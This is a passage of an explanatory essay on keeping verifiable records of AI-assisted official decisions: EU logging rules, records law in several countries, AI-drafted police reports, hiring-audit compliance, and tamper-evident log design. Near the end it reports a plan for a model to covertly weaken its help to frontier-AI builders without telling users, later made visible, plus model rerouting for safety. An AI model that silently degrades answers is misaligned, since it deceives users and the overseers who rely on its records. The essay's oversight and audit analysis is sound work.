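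The most useful change for deployers elsewhere may be that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now cover Article 26. The guidelines could clarify when logs are "under their control" if the system runs on someone else's servers, and how to choose a retention period.

### The unfinished standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, the system of a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Two standards on logging are in preparation. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European standards body CEN is building on it with a second standard, which is linked to the Act.

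CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. On that schedule, providers would have about six months to adapt before the first duties apply.

The European draft confirms that Article 12 has a narrow aim. It describes traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for a regulator or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can pass that test and still be wrong about a particular claimant. The draft doesn't mention claimants, their lawyers or judges as readers of the log.

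The international draft would record a little of what people do. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists three triggers for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. An entry may contain the time, the component, error details and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. A log that follows this pattern should therefore show that a caseworker overrode a score, and perhaps which caseworker did so. Accepting a score is less likely to count as an intervention, although that is where automation bias would appear.

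### Six months against a benefits dispute

Suppose a benefits agency starts using a scoring system in January 2028. The system is a new model, so the logging duties apply from the start. In March the system gives a woman's housing claim a fraud risk score of 81 out of 100, and a caseworker stops her payments. The example assumes she acts promptly at every stage. The dates below are invented, and procedures vary by country.

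| Date | Event | Age of the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2028 | The system scores the claim and the caseworker stops payment | New |
| 7 April 2028 | The claimant objects to the agency | 4 weeks |
| 7 July 2028 | The agency rejects her objection | Nearly 4 months |
| 4 August 2028 | She goes to court | Nearly 5 months |
| 10 September 2028 | The six-month minimum ends | 6 months |
| 20 October 2028 | The court asks the agency for its file | Over 7 months |
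| 12 February 2029 | The court hears the case | 11 months |

The log entry could be gone almost six weeks before the court asks for anything. A claimant who acts more slowly, or who first learns about the scoring system during the case, would be in a worse position. Such a delay is plausible, since in one American case eight months passed before a court ordered the production of missing AI materials.

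Other periods in the Act are far longer. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A judge in 2029 could therefore study how the provider designed and tested the system, but might find no record of how the system handled this claim. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises, and it can also order them to retain data. Its powers mainly concern AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and they don't cover an ordinary customer such as the agency.

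Under Article 26(6), the agency must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, so six months may not be enough. If the system helps decide who gets benefits, and people can challenge those decisions in court, the logs should arguably last as long as a challenge is possible. The agency could reply that the logs exist to monitor the system, and that six months is plenty for that. The wording allows both arguments, but the first seems stronger because the article refers to the purpose of the system, not the purpose of the logs.

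CEN's draft gives it some support. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require logs to last until people can identify and attribute the harm. An eviction is harder for the agency to undo than missed benefits, which it can pay back. Much will depend on whether the provider considered evictions when it assessed the risks.

Other laws can lengthen or shorten the retention period. National rules on court files or archives may require the agency to keep the entry for years. Data protection law, which Article 26(6) specifically mentions, generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and a cautious agency might therefore delete everything on the first permitted day. A foreseeable appeal is a good reason to keep at least the entry on the disputed claim.

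The agency could avoid most of the problem by copying the score, input data and model version into the claimant's file on the day of the decision, and keeping them for as long as the file. It should also suspend deletion as soon as someone objects. Neither step would help a claimant who suspects that the system scores people like her too harshly, because she would need to compare her score with those of many others, most of whom never objected. The agency would have to keep a sample of complete logs, with names removed, for several years to make that comparison possible.

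## What do other governments require officials to record, and do they comply?

Rules in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom each cover some of what the file on licence 7731 contains, but none of those described here covers all of it. Compliance is also hard to check. New York City, for example, requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish audits of it. Researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, but couldn't tell whether any of the other employers had broken the law.

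A duty to keep records covers only records that already exist, so an agency breaks it by deleting a saved prompt but not by using a tool that never saves prompts. An official who has a duty to create a record breaks it by deciding without writing anything down.

Some governments keep registers of AI systems, which describe the tools but don't record individual decisions. Oregon Enterprise Information Services' April 2026 draft policy, *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, would cover both by listing every AI application that state agencies use or develop and setting standards for documenting the human role in the process. The draft exempts basic features of common products, such as predictive text in word processors.

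### What US agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to "make and preserve" adequate documentation of their decisions, and their policies must cover substantive decisions made orally. It is less clear whether agencies must also keep a record of the AI's part in a decision.

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what people do with it, and that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create one. If Moreno worked for a US agency, saved her prompts in its systems and sent them to Lindqvist, the prompts would probably be records, but they probably wouldn't be if she kept them only as a reminder. An answer that stays on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude doesn't necessarily count as something the agency has received.

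Under the National Archives memo, agencies should also consider whether anyone relied on the AI material to make a decision, so an unsaved answer that settled the matter may still count as a federal record. Each agency makes that judgement itself, and the memo offers no single approach for all of them. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August.

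Its treatment of logs could make investigations harder. A log of everything an agency's staff do with AI doesn't become a federal record just because the agency holds it. It becomes one if, for example, the security department extracts part of it to investigate an employee. Agencies can dispose of non-records without an approved schedule, so they could delete the log before anyone realises that a decision went wrong.

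Even a federal record may not last long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The raw output in the licence case arguably qualifies, so once Moreno had saved her shortened version, the agency could delete the original, including the low-confidence warning she cut. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so a duty to preserve evidence for a court case could still prevent the deletion.

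Agencies can require more. The memo suggests that an agency might tell staff who handle freedom of information requests to save the prompts they use to search for documents, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn statement. The same reasoning would apply to any briefing that a court might examine.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to requiring a record of each decision. It applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or businesses, or help officials make them. Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must also document the system's decisions. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

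A Canadian version of the licence case could well fall under the directive, since a suspension affects the exporter's interests and the assistant helps the official decide. A briefing on next year's budget would not, because the budget isn't an administrative decision about a particular client. The published assessment describes the system, so an exporter who wants to know what happened in her case needs the department's internal documentation.

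Australian federal guidance leaves more to the agency's judgement. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies to keep more material where the risk is higher, and warns that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records. An agency that wants to keep a prompt may therefore have to move it into another system, either by relying on staff to remember or by paying for software that does it automatically.

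At state level, a 2023 research paper by Public Record Office Victoria distinguished two kinds of AI. The office's existing policy on approvals covered systems that make decisions or carry them out, with an emphasis on transparency. The paper recommended new advice for generative AI, with an emphasis on accuracy, because these tools can invent content. An AI briefing raises both concerns because the model only writes text, but a director may suspend a licence based on that text.

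### Police reports with two authors

California has a more specific rule, which covers police reports written with the help of AI. Axon, which supplies police body cameras, sells software for this called Draft One. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software transcribes a camera's audio and generates a narrative from the transcript. The officer adds what the microphone missed, corrects mistakes and signs a statement that she has reviewed the text. She then submits the report or pastes it into her department's own records system.

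The finished police report can decide whether somebody faces charges. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites the state's public defenders as saying that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file cases. The analysis also describes how a medical AI system labelled an HIV-positive patient an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles. If an officer signed a report with a similar mistake, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the officer or the software had introduced it.

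In July 2025, the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, saved neither its first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

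Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon's defence that it designed Draft One to mirror the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report. EFF replied that an officer who revises her own words produces one account, whereas Draft One's text and the officer's edits come from two parties. EFF has the better argument, because the AI's draft shows which sentences the officer may never have written, rather than just how she changed her mind.

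Some departments couldn't list the reports involved. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for theirs, the department said it had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find its reports because it required a disclosure line in each one. It searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025. Utah had already passed a law on AI-written police reports, according to EFF. The text of California's law, which CalMatters (2025) publishes, has four main requirements for a report that AI writes in full or in part:

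- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

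The law doesn't require agencies to record the exact model version, the prompts or the reasons for any edit. It covers only software that drafts narratives from recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply when an officer asks a general chatbot to tidy up her typed notes.

Earlier, broader versions of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, and one version in committee would have required a log of everyone who changed a report. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police union group, objected to the cost. It also feared that a disclosure on every page would make honest reports look unreliable, and that officers might break the rules by using a spellchecker. After the changes, its president told KVPR that legislators had significantly narrowed the bill (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025).

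The narrower version still gives a defence lawyer most of what she needs when only one officer edits the draft, because she can compare the first draft with the final report. It works less well when a supervisor also edits the report, because the law doesn't require the record to show who made each change.

### What the software now keeps

The public defenders had told legislators that Draft One already had everything the bill required. But it didn't save first drafts, so Axon had to add a feature that does. The law therefore changed a product that many departments outside California also use, although those departments don't have to turn the feature on.

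The setting is off by default. Axon explains that this gives departments time to update their policies and retention schedules first, but a department in California breaks the law if nobody turns it on. A second setting deletes each draft along with the recordings behind it. Axon's guide warns against using this second setting if a department keeps its reports longer than its recordings, because it would delete drafts too early.

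Before Draft One generates a draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include in the narrative. The system logs that she added something but doesn't store what she added. The saved draft therefore separates the software's text from her later edits, but not from these earlier details. If she types "he clenched his fists" and the sentence appears in the saved draft, a lawyer will see it in a text marked as AI-generated and can't tell whether it came from the officer, from somebody's words on the recording, or from the model.

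The log is more useful for spotting evasion. By default, Draft One blocks reports on felonies or arrests, though departments can lift those limits. The log shows when an officer enters a felony, is blocked, and then changes the entry to a lesser charge.

The software can also insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before she can submit the report. Or it can require her to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words around counts as changing them, so she could meet this requirement without checking any facts. These measures make it harder to submit a draft unread, but a log showing that 20 per cent of the text changed is weak evidence of a careful review.

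Fresno's police department told KVPR that it already produced the disclosure, the signed acknowledgement and the audit trail, and was working with its supplier on storing the first draft. It didn't expect the law to be especially burdensome. This is one department's forecast from before the law took effect, but it suggests that the union group's fears about cost applied mainly to the earlier versions.

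Defence lawyers also have a reason to look for faults in police reports, as do prosecutors who don't want a case to collapse. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported in November that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. Police have more reason to comply when a prosecutor can reject their report than when nobody checks whether they followed a rule.

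### Counting what organisations publish

The UK and New York City have rules that require publication, so outsiders can count the published records. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, including its purpose, its data and the role of human staff. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public.

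Government bodies were slow to publish records at first. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, surveyed 87 of them in 2023 and found that 32 were using AI. By January 2025 the public register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the first counts organisations and the second counts tools, and the standard doesn't cover every tool. The register has grown since, but a citizen who doesn't find a tool there still can't tell whether the department has no such tool, considers it exempt or hasn't filled in the form.

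New York City's Local Law 144 has produced better evidence about the same problem. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

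Some of those employers weren't hiring in the city at the time. Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts only the 267 employers in the same study that had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction. Among these, the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, so the rates remain at about 5 and 4 per cent. They spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer and may have missed documents in obscure places, but a job applicant would probably give up sooner. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit and found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

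The low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a person's judgement. Two companies could buy the same software, and only the one that says its managers give the score the most weight would have to publish an audit. Since outsiders can't see how managers weigh the score, a missing audit may mean that the company is breaking the law, is exempt, or has no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance".

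Officials could avoid a duty to record AI advice in the same way. If the duty applied only when advice "influenced" a decision, Lindqvist could say, perhaps sincerely, that she had used the briefing just for background, and nobody could easily contradict her.

### When the assigned reader doesn't read closely

New York City assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which handles complaints and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The state Comptroller audited the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective.

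DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

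Some of the 17 potential problems may turn out to be lawful, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The city's reviewers had the documents and missed most of what a second team noticed. The complaints system was no safeguard either. Applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, so they have no reason to complain (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

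Internal decision records would be harder to check than these audits, because a student can search a company's website, but few people can open the government system that holds the file on a ministerial briefing. If officials leave the rationale blank or the software stops saving retrieved passages, the fault could go unnoticed for years, until someone needs the file. The incentives also differ, since a company may fear that publishing an audit will invite a discrimination lawsuit, while an official gains little by disabling an automatic log. The evidence from New York is therefore more worrying for the parts of a record that people must write or declare than for the parts that software captures.

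### Can enforcement be fixed?

The department in New York thinks its failures can be corrected and has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will route complaints properly, train its staff, follow written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations would help with the problem of scope by showing inspectors how prominently the score appears and what a manager has to do to override it.

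The city is also setting up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess its agencies' tools and take public complaints. The law required the office by June 2026. In August, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more about the office's work. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Its technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

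Regularly checking a random sample of decision records would take fairly little staff time. At ten hours a file, one person could check 100 of a ministry's files in a little over half a year. If 5 per cent of all files lacked the AI's raw output, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one such file. If the fault affected one file in a thousand, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling can therefore show that officials are neglecting a requirement in general, but it will usually miss a single falsified file.

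The sample would also have to include decisions that supposedly involved no AI. Otherwise inspectors would see only the files of officials who had admitted using it, much as the students in New York saw only the audits that employers chose to publish. A ministry could require every submission to state whether AI contributed. A false "no" would be a misstatement by a named official, and inspectors could check it against the supplier's usage data. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to identify their AI-written reports for a journalist, Axon supplied the data because it had been tracking the reports internally.

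## How can a log be built so that later changes show?

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can change it. Suppose the exporter in the licence case threatens to sue in January 2027. Moreno could ask a friend who runs the ministry's database to delete the 11.20 entry, so that the missing warning looks like the model's fault. Lindqvist could add a sentence of doubt to her rationale and date it 9 November. An intruder who had planted a false document among the sources could delete the entry that records its retrieval. In an ordinary database, anyone with full administrator rights may be able to make any of these changes in a minute without leaving a trace.

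In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach accept that it is impractical to stop people from altering files on a machine they control. They aim instead for a tamper-evident log, in which an outsider can detect the alteration.

### Chaining the entries together

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

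C_i = H(C_(i−1) ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "joined end to end".

In a toy version, the entries are the numbers 12, 45 and 30, the chain starts from C_0 = 0, and each "hash" C_i is the last two digits of 7 × C_(i−1) + X_i. The chain is then 12, 29, 33. Changing the 45 to 46 makes it 12, 30, 40. A person who wrote down the final 33 can tell that something changed, even if she never saw the original entries.

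In the toy version, a forger could hide the change by also altering the last entry from 30 to 23, which brings the final number back to 33. Real hash functions prevent this in practice. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second entry with the same hash as the first.

An administrator who changes entry 6 can still recompute every hash from there on, and the forged chain will look valid. She can also delete the last few entries, because what remains is a valid shorter chain. Readers can detect either change only if someone she doesn't control kept a copy of one of the hashes she replaced or deleted.

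### Signatures and disposable keys

A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The log's software signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not produce one. This stops an outsider from passing off a forged log as the ministry's, but an administrator who can use the private key could still do so.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed keys that the machine destroys as it goes. The logging machine begins with a secret key, A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j* it computes:

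Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), and then A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

Y_j is the chain's hash up to entry j. A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. After each entry, the logging machine replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds key 501. She can't reverse the hash function to get key 500, so she can't forge any earlier entry. She can delete entries, but the trusted machine can compute every key from the first one, A_0, and will detect the deletion the next time it checks the log. A signed-off closing entry, made in the same way, shows whether somebody has cut the log short.

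The design also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type. A ministry could therefore let a reviewer read the human edits but not the secret passages, and she could still check the whole chain.

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects only entries made before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder can make the machine write anything. It also assumes that the machine erased its old keys. That assumption is reasonable if the worry is a hacker, but in a dispute over the ministry's own conduct, the suspects include the people who set up the machine. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log-keeper may be dishonest from the first day, which seems the better assumption for decision records.

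### Proving when an entry existed

An administrator can set a computer's clock to any date, so a time in a log is only as trustworthy as the people who run the computer. A timestamping authority supplies a time from outside. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol for this. The ministry sends the authority a hash of the text, so the authority never sees the text itself. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a unique serial number.

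The token proves that the text existed by that time. If Lindqvist rewrites her rationale in January, she can't get a token dated 9 November. But the token doesn't show when she wrote the text, which could have been weeks earlier. It also doesn't stop her from timestamping two rationales, one for suspending the licence and one for leaving it alone, and later producing whichever looks wiser. To prevent that, the ministry would have to accept only rationales that appear in a single shared log, where a reader would find both.

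### A Merkle tree, worked by hand

To check one entry against a later hash in a plain chain, a reader has to work through everything in between. A Merkle tree shortens the job by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash as:

- for an entry *d*: H(0x00 ‖ *d*)
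- for a pair: H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

Using different bytes, 0x00 and 0x01, prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch holds the rest.

Suppose the log for licence 7731 has eight entries by 15.05:

1. Moreno's first question
2. The retrieved passages
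3. The sanctions search
4. Her request for a recommendation
5. The model's raw output
6. Moreno's edit
7. Osei's objection
8. Lindqvist's rationale

Their hashes are h1 to h8, and h56 is the hash of the pair h5 and h6. The exporter's lawyer wants to confirm that the ministry hasn't altered entry 6. The ministry gives her the text of that entry, its position and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She computes h6 herself from the text and works upwards.

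| Step | Hash supplied | What the lawyer computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h5 | h56 = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6) |
| 2 | h78 | h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78) |
| 3 | h1234 | root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678) |

If her root equals the one an outside body has held since November, entry 6 is the original. If somebody had changed the stated reason from "length" to "duplicate sentence", h6 and every hash above it would be different.

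Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

A single ministry might not notice the saving, because if it logs nine entries for each of 10,000 briefings a year, the hashes for the whole chain come to less than 3 megabytes. Trees are much more useful when many organisations share one log, or when outsiders need to check entries often. They also let the lawyer verify her client's entry without receiving anyone else's.

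### Proving that the log only grew

At 15.10 Lindqvist decides, and her decision becomes entry 9, which gives the log a new root. An outsider who holds the old root needs a consistency proof, which shows that the first eight entries are still there in the same order. Here the proof is a single hash, h9, because the outsider can check that the new root equals H(0x01 ‖ old root ‖ h9). When the old number of entries isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes. Going from six entries to seven takes three, and the number is at most log2 of the log's size, rounded up, plus one.

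One successful check covers every entry under the older root, whereas a random sample of files could miss an altered one. But the check only compares hashes, so the ministry or an auditor must also recompute the hashes from the stored text. An ordinary computer could do that for a year's briefings in minutes.

A log is tamper-evident only if someone checks it, however good the mathematics. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a log-keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular root, she can tamper with the entries it fixes without being detected. They suggest that auditors check at random, so that the log-keeper can't tell which roots are safe to falsify.

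### Outside witnesses and two versions of the truth

A dishonest log-keeper can also keep two trees, one with Moreno's edit and one without, and show the first to the auditor and the second to the court. Each tree has valid signatures and grows consistently from one day to the next, so neither the auditor nor the court can detect the fraud alone. Engineers call this equivocation, or a split view.

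Readers can guard against this by comparing roots. If the auditor and the court hold two different signed roots for the same log at the same size, they have proof of misconduct that the log-keeper can't plausibly deny, since she signed both. Readers can pass roots among themselves, which engineers call gossip, or the log-keeper can publish each root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach mention. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines enter one another's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a forger would have to corrupt several at once.

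A ministry could send its root every hour to the national audit office and the national archives. Each would act as a witness by asking for a consistency proof from the last root it received and storing the new one. The witnesses would never see a briefing, and their copies would take up a few hundred kilobytes a year. However, someone could still remove an entry without a trace before the next root went out. Moreno made her edit at 11.20, so if the next root went out at noon, she would have had 40 minutes to remove the entry. With a daily root, she would have had until the end of the day. To shorten this window, the log could return a signed root as soon as it accepts an entry, and the user's own computer could forward that root to a witness at once.

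### What website certificates teach

The longest experience with such logs comes from the web. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certification authority has issued the site a certificate. If an authority wrongly issues a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, the criminal can pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public, append-only logs of certificates, so that the bank can watch for ones it never requested.

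The logs neither prevent nor detect bad certificates. Laurie and colleagues rely on the bank to check the logs, and on browsers to reject certificates that no log has accepted. The risk of rejection gives the authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Laurie and colleagues also concede that a log could show different views to different readers, and their specification leaves the solution to other work.

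A ministry could copy the second incentive fairly easily by having the minister's office refuse any AI-assisted submission that arrives without proof of logging. The first is harder to copy because a bank knows which certificates it asked for, while an exporter doesn't know what entries the ministry's log should contain and probably can't see it. The ministry would need an inspector to take the bank's place, and New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that appointing one isn't enough.

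Engineers have since generalised the design. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a "transparency service" that works rather like a notary. Somebody signs a statement and submits it. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the log includes the statement, and anyone can verify it offline. The paper's sample receipt, for the last entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes, as in the licence example. An organisation can register one statement with several services, so a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

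Birkholz and colleagues wrote mainly for software suppliers, but others want to use the design for AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many internet standards. Its page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* dates the architecture to June 2026 and lists 39 related documents. About half concern AI, including a proposal to tie an AI agent's actions to the decisions behind them. These are individual drafts, not agreed standards, so a ministry that adopted one now might have to change its format later. According to a separate IETF draft, browser policies already often require websites to provide proof from two or more logs.

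### Write-once storage

All these methods detect deletion, but none can restore deleted text. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a log that an intruder couldn't delete.

Crosby and Wallach observe that the security of write-once storage depends on the device working correctly. Even if the device works, an administrator could copy the log to a new disc without entry 6 and throw the old disc away. A root held by a witness would expose the switch but wouldn't recover the entry.

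The two approaches work well together. Once a branch of the tree is full, its hashes never change, so the software can write them to a write-once disc as the log grows. The ministry would still need a second copy of the text in another building, under someone else's control, in case a fire destroys the first or an insider with access tampers with it.

### False entries and missing ones

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If Moreno cut the warning because she wanted the licence suspended, but typed "length" as her reason, every proof will confirm that she typed "length". If a faulty program records version 12 of the system prompt while sending the model version 13, the tree will preserve the error. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. In an email that Travis H. (2006) reproduces in *Interesting bit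 of a quote*, Kelsey says of his own design that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

A correction should therefore be a new entry that refers to the old one and leaves it in place, so that readers see both. In an electronic log, this does the same job as the single line that the emergency commander draws through a mistake and initials.

Omissions are harder to find. If the software never logs a question, the chain links the entry before it directly to the entry after it, and every proof still succeeds. Numbering helps if the source of the events assigns the numbers, rather than the log. If the AI assistant numbers each answer as it produces it, a missing answer 5,002 leaves a gap between 5,001 and 5,003 that somebody has to explain. If the log assigns numbers on arrival, the next answer becomes 5,002 and no gap appears. Even with numbering at the source,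 a missing latest answer doesn't show until another follows it, which is a reason to have the assistant send a short "still running" entry every few minutes.

Comparing the log with a second source can also reveal gaps. If the supplier's invoice covers 412 answers in a week and the log contains 409, three are missing from the log. The comparison works best when the supplier and the ministry have no shared reason to hide something. It can't reveal questions that officials put to a chatbot through private accounts.

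### Deleting data from a log that can't forget

European data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. A log that nobody can alter makes both rules hard to follow. If the ministry removes a claimant's name from an old entry, the entry's hash no longer matches, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

The usual solution is for the ministry to keep the text in its own storage and put only the text's hash in the shared log. When the ministry has to erase the text, the hash stays in the log. The tree remains valid because proofs for other entries need only that hash.

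A hash can reveal the text it was made from, even after that text is erased. If an entry consists of a nine-digit identity number, a computer can hash all one billion possibilities within minutes and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and erase the salt along with the text so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

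The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) deal with the same conflict in blockchains, which are append-only logs that many parties copy. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's privacy regulators, adopted the final text in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the approach is to keep the original data off the chain and put salted or keyed hashes on it. A ministry's log needn't be a blockchain, but the same approach would be wise.

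Another method is to encrypt each file under its own key and destroy the key when the file is due for deletion. This also works for backups and write-once discs, which the ministry can't edit. But it fails if anyone kept a copy of the key or if the encryption is broken, which may happen within 20 years, so erasing the text is safer where the ministry can do it.

Either way, the deletion destroys evidence, and an official could use privacy as an excuse to remove an awkward file. The ministry should at least log who ordered each deletion and which rule they relied on. Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger safeguard, which they call safe deletion. The software labels each entry, for example with the date until which the ministry must keep it, and each pair in the tree carries the later of the two dates below it. The ministry can then delete a whole branch once its latest date has passed, and prove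 to an auditor that it removed nothing it still had to keep.

The labels become part of the hashes, so the ministry can't extend a term when a claimant appeals. The deletion software therefore has to check a separate list of disputed files before it erases anything.

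## Can a record prove which model answered and which sources it read?

The log for licence 7731 gives the model version as "brief-2026-09-14". If a witness holds the log's root, the ministry can prove that nobody has changed this entry since November. But the ministry's software copied the version name from the supplier's reply, so the entry can't prove which weights produced the briefing, only which version the supplier named.

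### One name, several models

Suppliers change the model behind a name for ordinary reasons. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, retired its V4 Flash model but kept the old name working by sending its requests to the newer V4.1 Flash. A log that stored only the requested name would still have listed V4 Flash when V4.1 Flash was answering. Some suppliers also reroute individual requests for safety. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex send suspected hacking requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

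The same weights can behave differently under different controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one set of weights released under two names, with extra safeguards on Fable. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the card's first version, which said Fable would give weaker help to people building frontier AI models. Anthropic planned to alter their prompts, steer the model's internal state or slightly adjust its weights, without telling the user or switching to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after protests and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8. An export briefing is very unlikely to have triggered the original safeguard, but a log could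 have named the model correctly without recording the interference.

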